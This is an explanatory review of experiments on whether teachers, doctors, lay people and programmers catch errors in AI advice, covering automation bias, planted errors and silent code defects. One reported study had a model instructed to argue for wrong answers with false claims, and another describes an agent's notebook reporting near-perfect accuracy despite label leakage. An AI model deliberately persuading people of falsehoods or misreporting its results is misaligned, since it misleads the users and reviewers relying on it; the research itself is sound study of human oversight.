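Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, asked 1,339 working teachers in Greece to review a mark given to a student's exercise in their own subject. The proposed mark was 5 out of 10 in every case, and always wrong. A list beside the exercise stated which of the student's five answers were correct. Some teachers saw four correct answers, which deserved an 8, while others saw one, which deserved a 2. The researchers told each teacher, at random, that the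 5 came from a colleague or from an algorithmic grading system. Each teacher then entered the mark they thought the work deserved.

The researchers measured how far this mark was from the fair one. A teacher who kept the 5 would be three points off.

| Proposed mark | Fair mark | Average gap, "colleague" label | Average gap, "AI" label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 (too harsh) | 8 | 1.4 | 1.6 |
| 5 (too lenient) | 2 | 1.9 | 1.8 |

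After adjusting for differences between the teachers, the researchers estimated that the AI label widened the gap by 0.30 points when the mark was too harsh, or 22% of the gap under the colleague label. The unadjusted averages differ by 14%. When the mark was too lenient, the label made no statistically significant difference.

The headline of Monash University's press release, *Study finds people more likely to trust AI than humans*, is broader than this result. Teachers deferred more to the AI only when it marked too strictly. The estimate for lenient marks is imprecise, so an effect as large as the one for harsh marks is still possible. However, in a combined analysis, the researchers found a significant difference between the effects for harsh and lenient marks.

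The AI label also mattered less than one might assume from the 22%. If every teacher had either kept the harsh 5 or corrected it to 8, these gaps would mean that 46% kept it when it was attributed to a colleague and about 56% when it was attributed to an AI. Teachers left much of the error in place under both labels. Some may have done so on purpose. Several commented that they consider illness, learning difficulties or a student's home life when grading, so they might let a generous 5 stand. This could explain why the gaps were larger for lenient marks under both labels.

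It isn't clear why the label mattered. The abstract attributes over half the effect to teachers seeing the harsh AI as more able and more responsible. That is hard to reconcile with the paper's finding that teachers rated the AI as less able than a colleague in both situations, though by a smaller margin when it was harsh. Teachers also gave these ratings after choosing a mark, so some may have rated the AI highly to justify having agreed with it.

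Years of teaching experience made no significant difference to the label's effect. The effect was clear among teachers who were under 51, had a postgraduate degree, taught humanities or felt confident with technology, but the differences between subgroups were uncertain. The experiment had no novices, and the task required no teaching expertise, since anyone who could count four correct answers out of five could work out that the fair mark was 8. The researchers made the fair mark easy to find so that they could isolate people's reluctance to overrule an AI. The teachers who kept the 5 therefore either didn't look at the list (the reward for taking part was a €0.50 donation to charity) or looked and left the mark alone. Because no teacher saw a correct mark, the experiment didn't test whether they could tell good AI marks from bad ones.

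### Experts who gave their own scores first

*EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026) included correct advice as well as planted errors. Twelve people in Taiwan with teaching experience scored 12 teaching videos from 1 to 5 on ten qualities, such as factual accuracy and pacing. They then saw an AI judge's scores and reasons, rated how much they agreed with each, and could revise their own scores. The researchers warned them that the AI could be wrong, but did not tell them that some of its scores had been replaced with false ones. The analysis compares 26 of these planted errors with 80 AI scores that were right to within a point.

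On a scale from 1 to 5, the experts' agreement averaged 2.73 for planted errors and 3.85 for correct scores. The researchers summarize this as an "area under the curve" of 0.77. The curve plots the hit rate against the false-alarm rate at every cutoff for flagging a score. The area under it is the probability that a randomly chosen planted error gets a lower agreement rating than a randomly chosen correct score, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discernment gives 1. Because the area covers all the cutoffs, it doesn't depend on how suspicious the experts were.

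If a rating of 1 or 2 counts as flagging an error, the experts caught 44% of planted errors and wrongly flagged 10% of correct scores. That is a d' of about 1.1, with a cutoff well on the reluctant side. They caught 29% of errors that were two points off, 41% of those that were three points off and 55% of those that were four points off. A four-point error on this scale turns the worst possible score into the best or the reverse, and the experts still failed to object to almost half of them. (Some of these misses were middling ratings of 3, which may reflect doubt.)

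The experts seldom changed their own scores, revising 21% when shown a planted error and 17% when shown a correct AI score. They had already scored the videos, so the right response to a false AI score was to leave their own alone. Dong and colleagues instead interpret the low revision rates as a sign that experts often recognize bad output without acting on it. Only 17% of the revisions made after seeing planted errors, or roughly 11 of 312 ratings, moved toward the false score. When the AI score was correct, nearly all the revisions were improvements. By this measure, the experts used the AI well, and better than their agreement ratings suggest.

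Scoring first may have helped the experts in Taiwan, who formed their own judgment before seeing the AI's scores, whereas the Greek teachers started with someone else's score of 5 in front of them. A fair test would also need a group that saw the AI's scores before giving its own.

These results provide little evidence about the effect of subject knowledge, because the researchers excluded planted errors that a person could spot only with knowledge from outside the video. One video happened to contain such an error. Its narrator said that DNA replicates in the first phase of meiosis, although it replicates before meiosis begins. The AI judge flagged the mistake, but all 12 experts accepted the explanation as essentially correct, and one commented on not knowing enough to judge. The experts were experienced in teaching but were probably novices in cell biology.

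### Does polished wording hide errors from experts?

In *Eclipsing Expertise*, written for the information systems conference AMCIS, Essaied, Mellouli and Khoury (2026) describe an experiment that tests whether experts find one logical error in an AI adviser's analysis. They vary how fluently the adviser writes but keep the analysis, including the error, the same. They suspect that polished language leads experts to check less. The abstract presents research in progress and gives no results.

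If experts reject the clumsy version more often under this design, they may have found the error, or they may just distrust clumsy writing. Showing other experts a correct analysis in both styles would separate the two explanations.

The closest available evidence concerns AI explanations. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 US radiologists 20 cases, each with a short description and a scan. One group worked without AI, and the others saw GPT-4's diagnoses in one of three formats. The errors were GPT-4's own rather than planted by the researchers.

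| Format of GPT-4's advice | Followed a correct diagnosis | Followed a wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis, little or no explanation | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| Ranked list of five diagnoses | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| One diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | 91–94% | 30% |

(The ranges reflect whether GPT-4's explanation was itself correct. For the list, the figures refer to the diagnosis at the top.)

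Radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning followed wrong diagnoses about as often as those who saw hardly any explanation, although the reasoning was three times as long. They also followed correct diagnoses slightly more often. So a detailed argument for a wrong answer didn't seem to mislead them more, and it may have given them something to check. Radiologists who saw a ranked list of five diagnoses did much worse. The researchers suggest that such a list looks complete and discourages people from thinking of a sixth.

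This is only indirect evidence about polish, since GPT-4 wrote fluently in every format. GPT-4 was wrong on just four to seven of the 20 cases, depending on the format, and not always on the same cases. A radiologist can make the same mistake as GPT-4 without being influenced by it, so part of the difference between formats could come from the cases.

The formats had broadly similar effects on overall accuracy for radiologists with more and less than 12 years of experience, and for generalists and specialists. But overall accuracy includes the cases GPT-4 got right.

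### How much experience protects doctors

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) remains the usual reference for comparisons by experience. All three groups of radiologists in the experiment did far worse when the supposed AI suggested a wrong category, but the very experienced radiologists were still right more than twice as often as the inexperienced ones.

The very experienced group contained only five people, who averaged more than 15 years of experience, according to *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America. A more basic limitation is that nobody read the mammograms without AI, so it is unclear whether the very experienced radiologists were better at resisting bad advice or just better at reading those images. The images with wrong suggestions may also have been harder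 than the rest.

In *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support*, Hedman, Kosuta and colleagues (2025) showed 259 Swedish primary care doctors and medical students 21 images of eardrums and asked whether each eardrum was normal, acutely infected or had fluid behind it. Participants first diagnosed all the images alone, which provided the missing unaided baseline. They then diagnosed them again with probabilities from an invented AI that was right on 18 images and wrong on three.

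| Clinical experience | 18 images, alone | 18 images, with right advice | 3 images, alone | 3 images, with wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical students | 69% | 83% | 35% | 17% |
| Up to 5 years | 64% | 81% | 40% | 24% |
| 6 to 10 years | 67% | 83% | 42% | 27% |
| 11 years or more | 71% | 87% | 56% | 36% |

The columns with advice resemble the mammography results. When the AI was wrong, the most experienced doctors were right about twice as often as the students, but they had also done much better on the same three images without advice. Wrong advice lowered their accuracy by 20 points and the students' by 18, so their advantage seems to come from knowing more at the start rather than from resisting the AI better. Hedman and colleagues conclude that less experienced doctors were misled more often. They base this on an index of automation bias, which was 1.2 for doctors with up to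 five years of experience and 0.9 for the most experienced. The accuracy figures don't clearly support this conclusion, and three images are too few to settle it.

The three images were also hard for everyone. Across all participants, accuracy on them was 41% without advice and 25% with wrong advice, a drop of 16 percentage points. Comparing the 25% with the 83% accuracy under right advice would overstate the effect of wrong advice. Some of the large drop in the mammography experiment could have a similar explanation.

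A rough check of the published counts also suggests that participants switched diagnoses to follow bad advice about as often as good advice. When their first diagnosis was right and the AI's was wrong, they switched to a wrong one 54% of the time (174 of 322 cases). When their first diagnosis was wrong and the AI's was right, they switched to the right one 51% of the time (784 of 1,530). Some would have changed their answers anyway, and a few of the wrong switches may have been to a diagnosis that the AI hadn't favored. Overall accuracy still rose from 64% to 75%, because the AI was usually right. Following it every time would have raised accuracy to 86%.

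A smaller experiment better supports the idea that expertise protects people. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms* (Kim, Schramm and colleagues, 2025) used real mistakes by commercial software that marks possible aneurysms (bulges in blood vessels) on brain scans. Nine radiologists read 20 scans twice, once with the marks and once without, at least four weeks apart. The software had put at least one false mark on half of the scans and only correct marks on the others.

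Without the software, trainees with up to a year in neuroradiology, board-certified radiologists and board-certified neuroradiologists each called the places it had wrongly marked certainly normal in 18 or 19 of 30 ratings. With the false marks visible, the trainees did so in only 7 of 30, the radiologists in 14, and the neuroradiologists in 19, the same as before. Because the groups were nearly equal without the software, the difference can't come from the neuroradiologists being better at reading those places unaided.

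The correct marks raised the share of aneurysms the trainees found from 69% to 100%. But the trainees correctly cleared fewer patients, 66% instead of 81%, though that drop could be chance. They seem to have followed the software whether it was right or wrong, while the neuroradiologists ignored its false marks. Each level had only three people, so one unusually careful neuroradiologist could have made much of the difference. Still, experience appeared to give more protection here than in the eardrum study, perhaps because these groups differed in training for this exact task, whereas the eardrum study counted years of clinical work of any kind.

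The latest of these experiments, *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues, 2026), tested 20 radiology residents on 15 invented breast-imaging cases. ChatGPT-4 Turbo wrote the cases and two radiologists checked them. Each case was a written report with a language model's estimate of the cancer risk. Every case had two versions, one with a suitable estimate and one with a misleading estimate, and each resident saw one version of each case. Harder cases in one condition therefore can't explain the results.

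| Residents | Right next step, good estimate | Right next step, misleading estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Years 1 to 3 | 77.3% | 45.3% |
| Years 4 and 5 | 90.7% | 89.3% |

Misleading estimates hardly affected the advanced residents, who had all completed a rotation in breast imaging. They also recognized that these estimates were wrong. Their median confidence in the AI's estimate was 5 out of 5 when it was right and 1 when it was wrong, compared with 4 and 3 for the junior residents.

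Fourth-year residents are unlikely to be harder to mislead than mammography specialists with 15 years of experience, so they probably did better because their task was easier. The reports described what the images showed, so the residents didn't have to find anything. The misleading estimates were 33 to 80 percentage points away from the suitable ones, and a resident who knew which descriptions suggest cancer could see that they didn't fit. The residents also answered online without supervision and could have looked things up. With only ten people in each group, the size of the advantage is uncertain, but its direction agrees with the aneurysm study.

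### Experts who reject good advice

Experienced doctors also make the opposite mistake of rejecting correct advice. *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence* reports how examiners changed their diagnoses of Barrett's esophagus, a condition that can lead to cancer, after seeing an AI's suggestion. In 16% of cases, they disregarded a correct suggestion and ended up with a wrong diagnosis. Experts were more likely than non-experts to abandon a correct diagnosis even though the AI agreed with it, and non-experts were more likely to use correct advice to fix a mistake. Both differences were barely statistically significant.

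In a larger project, *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) found that AI predictions did not improve radiologists' performance on average, partly because the radiologists gave them too little weight. This is compatible with the experiments in which wrong advice ruined doctors' accuracy, because someone who follows an AI half the time, whatever its advice, relies on it too little when it is right and too much when it is wrong. The doctors in the eardrum study followed the AI about half the time, whether it was right or wrong. Telling them to trust it less would have prevented some errors and caused others, and would probably have lowered their scores overall, because the AI was right on 18 of 21 images.

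### Noticing an error without acting on it

People may accept bad advice because they don't look closely enough to doubt it, which gives them little chance to use their expertise. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, a trade press article, describes a study in which the share of cancers that radiologists found fell from 71% to 39% when an AI wrongly suggested there was none. The radiologists also looked at the images less often and for less time in those cases.

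Other people seem to reach the right judgment and then follow the AI anyway. In the experiment by Dusunceli Atman and colleagues, residents put each case in a risk category and chose a next step, such as a biopsy or a routine follow-up. When the AI's estimate was misleading, they still chose the right category in 93 cases, but in 18 of those they chose the next step that fit the AI's wrong estimate instead of their own category. The advanced residents chose only eight wrong next steps in total under misleading advice, so at least ten of the 18 came from the junior residents, who made only 29 of the 93 correct categorizations. The junior residents therefore followed the AI's mistake when choosing the next step in at least a third of the cases they had categorized correctly.

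The researchers interpret this as handing over responsibility, and note that the AI's number may have reassured the residents. The residents may also have taken the AI's advice because they were unsure which next step belonged to which category. Junior residents with a good estimate chose the right next step far more often than the right category (77% against 57%), which suggests that they sometimes relied on the AI for the plan. Asking the residents to plan some cases without an estimate would show how often they could match a plan to a category by themselves.

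Doctors can also have practical reasons to act on advice they don't believe. Two radiologists in the aneurysm study told Kim and colleagues that they would feel bound to follow up a mark from the software even if they doubted there was an aneurysm, because of the legal risk if they were wrong. Another said that referring doctors become uneasy when they hear of an AI finding, so the radiologist has to justify disagreeing with it. In the experiment, false marks clearly increased follow-up recommendations only among the trainees, whose MRI recommendations rose from 9 to 21. But the scans were anonymized and nobody could sue. In a hospital, a neuroradiologist might recognize a false mark immediately and still order the extra scan.

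## Errors met by people without special training

Few of the experiments on professionals included anyone from outside the profession, so most evidence about non-specialists comes from separate studies of students and people who do paid tasks online. The public generally knows that AI makes mistakes. Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026), in *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*, surveyed 1,503 US adults in May 2025, and 70% said that generative AI does so at least sometimes. Of those who answered a question about checking, about three quarters said they check its output at least some of the time, for example against other online sources. Experiments with known right answers can show how often that checking finds an error, which a survey can't.

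### The same average with fewer corrections

In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected 35,613 judgments from 416 non-specialists on 3,957 questions. Some questions asked for facts or posed logic puzzles. Others described a task for a household robot and asked whether the robot should refuse it. Three people answered each question in each condition, and their most common answer counted as the group's answer.

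Some committees worked without AI. Others saw up to three possible answers from Claude Sonnet 4.6, in random order, with a short reason for each. In the third condition, Gemini 3 Flash split the question into smaller ones and filled in answers where its confidence was high. People could edit these answers.

Accuracy was 62.5% without AI, 61.7% with Sonnet's help and 64.5% with Gemini's, so AI help seems to have made little difference overall. Shi and colleagues also split the questions by whether the model giving the help had answered them correctly on its own.

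| Questions | Committees without AI | Committees with that model's help |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet was wrong | 36.7% | 20.6% |
| Sonnet was right | 76% | 84% |
| Gemini was wrong | 36.2% | 21.8% |
| Gemini was right | 78% | 89% |

(The rounded figures follow from the published totals and from gains of 7.3 points with Sonnet and 11.5 with Gemini.)

Sonnet alone was right on about 65 of every 100 questions. With its help, committees got about five more of those 65 right and about six fewer of the 35 it got wrong, so the changes nearly canceled out. With Gemini's help, they got about seven more right among the questions Gemini answered correctly and about five fewer among those it missed, which raised the average by two points.

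The loss would be harder to notice with a more accurate model. If Sonnet were right 90% of the time and its help had the same two effects, overall accuracy would rise by about five points. A manager would call that a success, even though the committees would correct only a fifth of Sonnet's errors instead of more than a third.

On the robot questions, part of the effect of AI help seems to have been that people judged more plans safe, whether or not they were. When a detailed plan was unsafe, accuracy fell from 89.7% to 81.2% with Sonnet's help and to 84.9% with Gemini's, while accuracy on safe plans rose.

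Shi and colleagues call these comparisons observational. They ran the conditions as separate studies in July and August 2026, and they can't confirm from their records that they assigned people at random. The people with AI help may therefore have differed from those without it. But if the people with AI help had just been less able or less careful, they should have done worse whether the model was right or wrong, and they did better when it was right.

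"Right" and "wrong" in the table refer to the model's answers when it worked alone, which could differ from the advice people saw. On some factual questions, the model could search the web when working alone but not when giving advice. Accuracy on one set of factual questions fell by 26 points with Sonnet's help, possibly because people followed bad suggestions on questions that Sonnet had answered correctly with a search engine.

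Some of the errors may also have been impossible to find. One task asked which of two chatbot replies the original user had preferred. In one case, the user preferred a reply that ended by asking about a movie they had watched, and all three people without AI chose it too. Sonnet's advice was that the question seemed out of place without earlier context, and all three people who saw this advice chose the other reply. Nobody in the study could see the earlier conversation, where the movie had presumably come up. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that a disagreement like this doesn't prove anyone reasoned badly.

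Still, the advice seems to have been persuasive. When Sonnet favored the wrong reply in this task but also listed the right one, people who picked from its list chose the right one only 16% of the time, far less often than if they had guessed between the two. The screen didn't show which reply Sonnet favored, so Sonnet's reasons probably swayed them.

People without specialist training were a useful check when they worked independently. Their committees corrected more of Sonnet's errors than Gemini did on seven of the eight sets of questions, even though Gemini was slightly more accurate overall. They tended to make different mistakes from the models. This is a reason to have reviewers write down their own answers before seeing the AI's, as the teaching experts in Taiwan did when they scored videos.

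### Trusting an assistant that is always wrong

The people in that study answered separate questions and had little chance to learn how reliable the AI was. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested whether people become more careful after an assistant repeatedly misleads them. Participants answered 30 two-choice questions on physics, probability, logic and general facts, and rated their confidence in each answer. They then discussed five of the questions with an AI model for up to five minutes each and could change their answers.

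The researchers instructed the model to argue for a particular answer and allowed it to say false things. On the first four questions, it argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the participant's group. On the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant. Some participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, and others got no feedback.

In the first two experiments, with 123 and 128 students, the fifth question was one the participant had been unsure about, and the model's answer was correct about half the time. The third experiment, with 420 students, was a harder test of the model's persuasiveness. Its fifth question was the one each participant had answered correctly with the most confidence (95% on average), so the model always argued for a wrong answer. The table shows how often participants adopted the model's answer to the fifth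 question.

| Participant's first answer | Feedback | Model right four times before | Model wrong four times before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsure | Yes | 95% | 61% |
| Unsure | No | 90% | 89% |
| Confident and correct | Yes | 67% | 21% |
| Confident and correct | No | 38% | 48% |

Without feedback, a model that had been wrong four times in a row was about as persuasive as one that had been right four times (38% versus 48%, a difference that could easily be chance). With feedback, people learned to distrust the unreliable model, though 61% of those who were unsure still followed it.

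Feedback also made people more vulnerable to errors by a model with a good record. After seeing the model proved right four times, two thirds gave up a correct answer they had been almost certain of. This may have been reasonable, since 45% of the answers that participants gave with at least 90% confidence across the experiments were wrong.

When people were unsure, they showed no sign of being able to tell the model's right answers from its wrong ones. On the final question of the first experiment, they accepted 82% of its wrong answers and 76% of its right ones. They did better on questions they had started out confident about. In the third experiment's conversations without feedback, they accepted 81% of the model's right answers and 48% of its wrong ones when it disagreed with them on one of the first four questions. If refusing an answer counts as flagging an error, d' is about 0.9.

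That advantage depended on conversation. Some participants in the third experiment saw only a one-line hint naming an answer. When the hint contradicted their first answer, they accepted it 25% of the time if it was right and 32% of the time if it was wrong. Conversation was more persuasive overall, but it also seems to have given people something to test, as GPT-4's step-by-step reasoning may have done for radiologists.

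Participants who resisted a wrong answer didn't become warier of the model that gave it. Jones and colleagues suggest that these participants were sure enough to keep their own answers but not to conclude that the model was unreliable. An office worker could likewise fix a chatbot's mistake and trust it just as much afterward.

Students who rated themselves as more expert in physics, logic or probability answered more questions correctly at the start, but they were no harder to persuade. This is weak evidence about expertise, since the ratings were the students' own and only 3% of them were "advanced". Students who enjoy effortful thinking were slightly harder to persuade.

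The persuasion rates are probably higher than they would be in normal use, because ordinary chatbots are not usually instructed to defend their mistakes and the researchers chose questions that people tend to get wrong. The comparison between feedback and no feedback is more likely to apply elsewhere, because the model had the same instructions in both conditions.

### Reacting to errors that are easy to see

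Participants who received feedback were given the right answer but still had to decide how much to trust the AI afterward. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, studied that decision with a diagram-drawing tool. They showed 577 US adults ten attempts, of which one, three or five had failed. For some participants the failures were on the simplest diagrams, and for others on the most complex. Participants then saw a summary of the results, so they did not have to detect the errors themselves.

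Participants next bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, with a 50-cent reward if it succeeded. The average bid was 27 cents after one failure, 24 after three and 21 after five. Someone who expected the tool to keep succeeding at the same rate, and who cared only about average winnings, would have bid 45, 35 and 25 cents. People did bid less after seeing more errors, but their average bid fell by only 6 cents, compared with 20 in this calculation. However, they had to write their own instructions for the new diagrams, and may have doubted their ability to do that well even with a good tool.

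Anthis and colleagues expected failures on easy diagrams to put people off more than failures on hard ones, because a tool that fails at simple things seems unpredictable. The average bid was 23 cents after failures on easy diagrams and 25 cents after failures on hard ones, a difference that could be due to chance. In an exploratory analysis, people who rarely or never read or watch anything about AI did bid less after seeing five failures on easy diagrams than after seeing five on hard ones.

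These averages combine bids on simple and complex diagrams. A person who learned that the tool failed only on simple diagrams should have bid less for those and more for the complex ones, which might leave the average unchanged. The main test could therefore miss people who had learned exactly where the tool was unreliable.

### Comparing non-specialists with professionals

None of these participants' careers depended on their answers. Shi and colleagues advertised $15 for about an hour's work, and Jones and colleagues paid nothing extra for correct answers. Professionals might try harder, so it matters whether rewards help people resist bad advice.

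Financial incentives help people answer somewhat more accurately when AI advice is wrong. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, asked people about minor visual details in films, with optional advice from an AI that was nearly always wrong. In an experiment with 812 people, those without AI answered 28% of the questions correctly, and those with it 10%. Average confidence was 30 without AI and 76 with it. When participants gained 10 cents for each right answer and lost 10 cents for each wrong one, they answered 33% correctly without AI and 17% with it. Part of the improvement with AI may have come from consulting it less often rather than getting better at spotting its errors. Participants could answer "I don't know" without penalty, but even with money at stake, they did so only 2% of the time when AI was available,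 compared with 21% without it.

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, tested people on reasoning puzzles that have tempting wrong answers. In their first experiment, access to AI raised accuracy by 25 points when the AI was right and lowered it by 15 points when the AI was wrong. In a later experiment, paying people for each correct answer and giving them feedback improved their performance, but faulty AI still made them less accurate. The payments were tiny compared with a bonus or the cost of a lawsuit, so they can't show what a professional would do under real pressure.

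As with professionals, correct advice helps people without special training and wrong advice hurts them, and a good average result can hide the harm.

The detection rates aren't comparable. Shi and colleagues kept only sets of questions on which a test model scored below 70%, so errors were common, and even specialists miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare. They also counted the majority answer of three people, which is more accurate than one person's answer. On questions about cultural knowledge, committees without AI scored 71%, while individuals averaged 60%. The participants also came from a pool of people paid to do AI-related tasks, so they may have had more practice at judging AI output than many professionals.

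The errors people notice also depend on whether they are told what to look for. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026), only one to three of ten experts mentioned any given type of hallucination in AI answers to scholarly questions until the researchers gave them a list of errors to look for. One expert noticed a false citation only because it got their own name wrong. A non-specialist with a checklist may well find more errors than a specialist without one.

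The studies also define success differently. The experts in Taiwan flagged 44% of planted errors, but they only had to disagree with the AI. The committees with Sonnet's help corrected 21% of its mistakes, which required giving the right answer. To measure the advantage of expertise, researchers would have to show experts and novices the same right and wrong outputs, with the same instructions and rewards. The comparison of tutors with crowd workers came close to this design, but the available results cover only the questions the AI got right.

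## Watching people check AI work

Detection rates show how many errors people missed, but not whether they failed to check the work, notice the error, identify it or correct it. To find out, researchers have recorded people working with AI.

### A model that predicted its own definition

In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026) watched 20 professionals at a large technology company do the same data-science task with the same AI agent, which carried out work in many steps by writing and running code. Five were data scientists, and the others were designers, product managers and software engineers. All 20 thought aloud as they worked.

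The task came from a hiring assessment that gives applicants several days. Participants had 30 minutes to build a prototype that predicts which employees will leave a company, using GitHub Copilot running Claude Sonnet 4.6. They had to submit a notebook, a document that combines code, results and explanation. The dataset did not record who had left. The researchers pointed this out in the instructions and asked participants to find a way around it.

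When the researchers tried the task beforehand with a single prompt, the agent's solution had a flaw called label leakage, which occurs when the information used to predict an outcome (the label) already contains the answer. For example, an agent might label anyone who works more than 50 hours a week "likely to leave", then train a model to predict that label from data that includes weekly hours.

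| Employee | Weekly hours | Agent's label | Model's prediction | What really happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 56 | Leaves | Leaves | Stayed |
| Ben | 53 | Leaves | Leaves | Left |
| Chen | 44 | Stays | Stays | Left |
| Dina | 41 | Stays | Stays | Stayed |

The predictions match the agent's labels for all four people, so the agent reports 100% accuracy, but the model is right about only two. Testing it on new employees wouldn't expose the problem, because the 50-hour rule determines their labels too. The real dataset doesn't have the last column, so nobody can calculate the true accuracy.

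Every figure in such a notebook can be correct, so a reader can notice the error only by asking where the label came from or by knowing that near-perfect accuracy at predicting resignations usually means a mistake.

Fifteen participants submitted a notebook with a trained model, and 11 of these notebooks had the flaw. None of the 11 authors noticed.

### Finishing the task and understanding it

Ma and colleagues measured expertise with 28 survey questions about data-science skills and split participants at the largest gap in scores into eight experts and 12 novices. Afterward they asked each person about the missing label, how the notebook defined its substitute, what kind of model it used, what information went into that model, and whether there was any data leakage.

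| | Experts | Novices |
|---|---|---|
| Average understanding score | 51% | 22% |
| Could explain the model's inputs | 4 of 7 | 1 of 10 |
| Saw the circularity | 2 | 0 |
| Notebooks with leakage, of those with a model | 4 of 6 | 7 of 9 |
| Ran the whole analysis and showed example outputs | 2 of 8 | 6 of 12 |

The experts understood leakage better than the novices did, but their notebooks had it almost as often. Two novices' notebooks had no leakage, although no novice showed awareness of it. A manager who saw only the notebooks couldn't have told who had understood the problem.

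The experts' scores also varied widely. Three of the eight scored zero on understanding, while no novice scored above 60%. The low-scoring experts had left nearly everything to the agent. One gave the work to three subagents, ignored their intermediate steps and ran out of time before reading the result. "I don't verify thousands of lines of code," this expert said. A rough calculation from the published averages suggests that, with this much variation, a gap as large as 51% to 22% would occur by chance about 12% of the time.

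The seven people with the highest understanding scores completed less of the required notebook than the other 11 did, averaging 30% compared with 76%. One designer sent the agent two prompts and submitted a complete notebook, but couldn't answer any of the questions about it. A data scientist answered all of the questions but completed only an eighth of the notebook.

How much people delegated seems to explain much of this. People who made more of the decisions themselves understood more but finished less. Experts more often explored the data, divided the problem into parts and challenged the agent's choices, while novices more often pasted in the instructions and accepted the output.

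The tradeoff may be smaller outside the laboratory, where people usually have more than half an hour. The scoring may also exaggerate it. The researchers didn't count questions about stages a participant hadn't reached, so people who built less had fewer questions to get wrong.

Effort didn't make up for the novices' missing knowledge. One skeptical designer kept reading the agent's work but admitted they "cannot really pick out issues". Another read the output line by line. Their notebooks both scored 38% for validity, below the novice average of 50%. Two other novices asked the AI to check itself, one by having agents criticize each other and one by asking whether the notebook included all the required parts. Their notebooks were complete, but neither novice caught the leakage.

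Participants who were more comfortable delegating to AI beforehand were more confident in their notebooks (a correlation of 0.68, where 1 is a perfect match), but graders didn't rate those notebooks any higher. The more trusting participants also tended to have more expertise, which may explain some of their confidence.

Participants then spent 30 minutes improving a plan and criticizing a notebook from a related analysis, without using AI. The researchers had planted eight defects in these documents. Fourteen of the 20 participants pointed out that the analysis left out employees who never used the product under study, which made it impossible to calculate how many people had adopted it. Nobody pointed out that the code skipped a cleaning step described in the text, or that the discussion never mentioned that the correlations were almost exactly zero. People mostly reported problems that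 they could see by reading the text, and not those that required comparing it with the code or results. But they were writing general feedback, and may have noticed some defects without mentioning them.

These results come from 20 people at one company, working with one agent on one task, and Ma and colleagues present them as hypotheses for larger studies. Participants also rated their own expertise, and a quarter of the 28 questions asked how often they used AI for data science, so the score combines knowledge of the subject with experience using AI.

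### Programmers who checked and still missed the defect

The analysts' task had no single right answer, but *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) used short programming tasks in which the researchers could verify whether each person had fixed an error. Thirty-six people who knew at least basic Python completed six tasks with a coding agent, in two rounds of three. In each round, the agent produced one correct solution, one that visibly failed the automatic checks, and one with a silent defect, which passed the checks but broke one of the written requirements. Participants knew that the checks covered only basic functions.

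In one task, the code had to add up each club member's charges and subtract their refunds, but the agent's version ignored the refunds. Running the supplied example again might not reveal the error. Entering a $40 charge and a $40 refund would, because the faulty code returns $40 instead of zero.

The researchers used recordings of prompts, tests and edits to trace what happened in 71 attempts at tasks with silent defects.

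| What the participant did | Attempts |
|---|---|
| Ran only the required checks | 6 |
| Added only generic checks, such as asking the agent to "check" the code | 23 |
| Tested a specific requirement that had nothing to do with the defect | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but misread it | 5 |
| Recognized the defect but didn't fix it | 4 |
| Recognized and fixed the defect after a relevant test | 26 |
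| Fixed it another way | 2 |

Participants left 43 of the 71 defects in place. In only six of these attempts did they do no checking of their own. Much more often they checked something that couldn't have revealed the error. Reminding people to check would therefore have addressed only a small part of the problem. (The recordings can't show silent reasoning, so some people may have examined the code more carefully than their actions suggest.)

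Programmers who rated themselves as more skilled fixed silent defects more often. Beginners fixed 17% of them, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. There were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, but the trend is unlikely to be due to chance alone. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

Confidence was a poor guide to success. Participants rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in about four fifths of the attempts where they missed the defect. Time was a better guide. Attempts that ended in a fix lasted 10.8 minutes on average, compared with 5.8 for the rest, though part of that difference is the time it takes to repair the defect after finding it.

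After the first round, participants saw how their three solutions had performed. They fixed 51.4% of silent defects in the second round, up from 27.8%.

| Share of attempts | Round 1 | Round 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Did some extra checking | 91.7% | 91.4% |
| Tested a specific requirement | 50.0% | 62.9% |
| Produced evidence of the defect | 41.7% | 57.1% |
| Recognized the defect | 30.6% | 54.3% |
| Fixed the defect | 27.8% | 51.4% |

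People were no more likely to check in the second round, but their checks seem to have improved. They also got better at interpreting the results, recognizing the defect in 11 of the 15 attempts that produced evidence of it in the first round and 19 of 20 in the second. The increases in recognizing and fixing defects were statistically significant, but those in the two rows above them were not.

Every participant received feedback, so practice alone could have produced the improvement. The three kinds of code also came in the same order in both rounds, so someone who learned that their second solution had a hidden failure could have guessed that the second task of the next round was a trap. One participant became suspicious of traps after seeing the results and checked more thoroughly. Dissanayake and colleagues don't report how often people damaged correct code, so it isn't clear how much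 of the gain came from better discernment and how much from general suspicion.

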